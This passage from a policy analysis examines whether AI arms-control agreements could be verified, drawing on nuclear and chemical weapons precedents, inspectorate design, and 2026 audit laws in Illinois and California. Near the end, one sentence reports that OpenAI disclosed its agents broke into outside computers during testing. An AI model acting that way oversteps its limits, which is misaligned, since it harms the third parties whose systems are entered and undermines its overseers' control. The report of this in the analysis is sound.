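The second feature is integration, or how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors who examine a widely used technology may learn about weapons and products that the treaty does not cover. A government therefore risks more by letting them in. Vaynman and Volpe applied both measures to 24 technologies used in weapons:

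| | Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Uses hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow use** | Long-range ballistic missiles: best prospects for agreement | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreement possible with close inspection |
| **Wide use** | Warships and aircraft: agreement possible with limited inspection | Satellites, cyber weapons and modern drones: almost no agreements |

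They call the bottom right corner the "dead zone", because states there need intrusive inspections but cannot safely accept them. Their main example is the failure of Cold War talks on anti-satellite weapons. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, because systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. Inspectors might have distinguished these systems from weapons by examining spacecraft up close, but the administration thought this would expose too much about other American military and civilian systems.

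Nuclear technology is also hard to assess from outside, since a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it for bombs. But the nuclear industry is fairly isolated, so a foreign inspector who tours an enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe think this helps explain why states accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

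Chemical weapons had a narrow military role, so governments could accept inspections without exposing the rest of their forces. But because civilian chemistry is used in much of the economy, industry pressed for limits on inspections to protect trade secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. The signs of a military purpose may lie deep in a system's code, and the same methods may run a country's weapons, intelligence analysis and commercial products. They conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges".

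That conclusion is too strong if inspectors can get an answer without seeing the code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes security features that would make chips record traces of their work, which equipment could then analyse confidentially. A government might accept a device that reported only whether a run had exceeded a limit. Both sides would first have to trust that the device was accurate and did not leak confidential information, and nobody has shown that rival powers would trust it.

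Other factors may also explain the historical evidence. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that politics and the balance of power affect arms control, and a government that wants a weapon has a reason to exaggerate how hard a ban would be to verify. Still, their argument applies better to military AI than to large training runs. States might let inspectors count chips at a few commercial data centres, but letting them examine the software that guides military drones would reveal far more.

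They suggest regulating behaviour instead of possession, because the effects of an action are easier to observe than the contents of a program. But, as with the Geneva Protocol, other states can respond only after the harm has happened.

### Who would inspect

Andersson Sundén and colleagues ask what kind of inspectorate a treaty would need, leaving aside whether the treaty is politically possible. They analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases. Under one such treaty, about thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. In treaties with many parties, 47.4 per cent of the mechanisms used inspectors from an international organisation, compared with 4.9 per cent in two-party treaties.

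International organisations also used remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues take this as support for a scheme with three layers:

1. A permanent network would monitor electricity grids, chip exports, patterns in the use of cloud services and data that companies volunteered.
2. Inspectors would visit sites after an anomaly or a state's request, and make routine visits to the largest facilities.
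3. Some anomalies in computing would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, without any government having to make an accusation.

The automatic trigger would start an inspection without one government having to accuse another. The political damage such an accusation can do helps explain why the Convention's challenge inspections remain unused. But states would have to agree on the trigger beforehand, and a jump in electricity use could come from new customers as easily as from a secret training run. A trigger sensitive enough to catch a violation that a developer spread over several months would also send inspectors to many innocent sites.

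The statistics are also better evidence of what negotiators have usually chosen than of what works. Even in the larger treaties, just under half of the mechanisms relied on an international inspectorate. None of the treaties covered software.

A new inspectorate would struggle to hire staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of OPCW and IAEA inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits most staff to seven years of service, which drives expertise away. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI organisation might attract better people if it also did research and had a more inspiring mission than policing.

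### What happens when a powerful state objects

Wasil and colleagues studied five arrangements: the IAEA, the OPCW, the US-Russian treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports. They conclude that an AI agreement would need strong verification and rules that could change with the technology. It might also give the leading AI powers more influence, just as the IAEA reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for states with advanced nuclear technology.

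The cases also show how quickly inspections can stop. Russia halted American inspections of its nuclear forces in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) draws a similar lesson from Iran. Inspectors confirmed that Iran had broken its nuclear obligations, and sanctions helped produce a deal in 2015. The United States left the deal three years later, even though other parties still supported it.

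Wasil thinks agreements can be useful despite such failures. He argues that an AI agreement does not have to be permanent, and that even ten years could give researchers time to learn how to control advanced systems. That is a reasonable aim for a pause on the most powerful models. It is less reassuring for a ban on certain uses, because an army would still have its reasons for wanting autonomous weapons when the agreement ended.

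### What companies and governments would lose

Chemical companies accepted inspection partly because they earned little from weapons. Inspectors at an AI company would examine its main product, its models. If a model's weights leaked, a competitor could run them at once. A leaked description of a chemical process is valuable too, but a competitor would still have to build a plant to use it.

AI companies have reason to want a common rule, because a company that delays a model for safety can lose customers to one that doesn't. Sofi observes that the companies best able to design such rules also have the strongest incentive to avoid any that would restrict them more than their rivals.

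A treaty that let only participating countries buy the most advanced chips might push AI companies to support it, as the Convention's trade restrictions pushed American chemical companies to support the Convention in 1997. This would work only if the countries that make those chips joined and smuggling stayed limited.

Governments would have to give up more than they did for chemical weapons. The United States had stopped making chemical weapons before the Convention opened for signature, and its armed forces did not need sarin. Defence ministries now buy AI models and want more. A government that inspected its own suppliers would have an interest in keeping the military versions of their models secret. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a treaty could offer members help with beneficial uses of AI, as the OPCW and IAEA do for chemistry and nuclear energy. This might attract countries with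 little AI industry, but it would offer much less to the United States or China.

### Audit laws and pledges of 2026

With no treaty in place, American states have started to require outside checks on developers. Illinois adopted the strictest of these laws on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's opposition to state regulation of AI developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the first state to make developers hire an independent auditor every year.

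The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Starting in 2028, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must undergo audits. Each company must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that gives expert help with a chemical weapon. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the Act and its own plan.

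Parts of the law resemble the Convention. Large developers must file a disclosure statement from January 2027, and a developer must publish the intended uses of each new model. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the company can require that the documents stay on its premises and can restrict note-taking, much as a chemical plant can under managed access. Developers must report serious incidents to state officials within 72 hours.

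But the auditor is a weaker check than an OPCW inspector. The company chooses and pays the auditor, although payment cannot depend on the result and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The law does not provide for visits to look for undeclared training. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For any company large enough to need an audit, $3 million is at most 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue.

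The compute threshold will also become outdated. At the same threefold annual rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train in 2026 will take about 3.7 × 10^24 in 2029. State officials must report on the law every year from 2029 and can recommend changes, but legislators would have to adopt them.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on 9 September 2026 that focus on AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January, sets up a voluntary system under which independent organisations can assess AI models, according to the California State Senate. MLex (2026) links the laws to OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into outside computers during testing, and predicts that audit requirements will follow.

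That month, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Such evaluators could see more than a yearly auditor, but a company that invites them can also ask them to leave. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, external auditing and board oversight, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police".

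None of these measures gives an outsider the right to inspect how an army uses AI. The Illinois law covers only nongovernmental developers, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes any "lawful activity of the federal government". A company that supplies the Pentagon must still publish a plan and undergo an audit, but the plan need not address the risks of lawful military use. The California laws and the companies' pledges apply to developers and the people who assess them. If a model passed every audit and the armed forces then connected it to weapons on their own computers, the auditor would have no right to examine the result.
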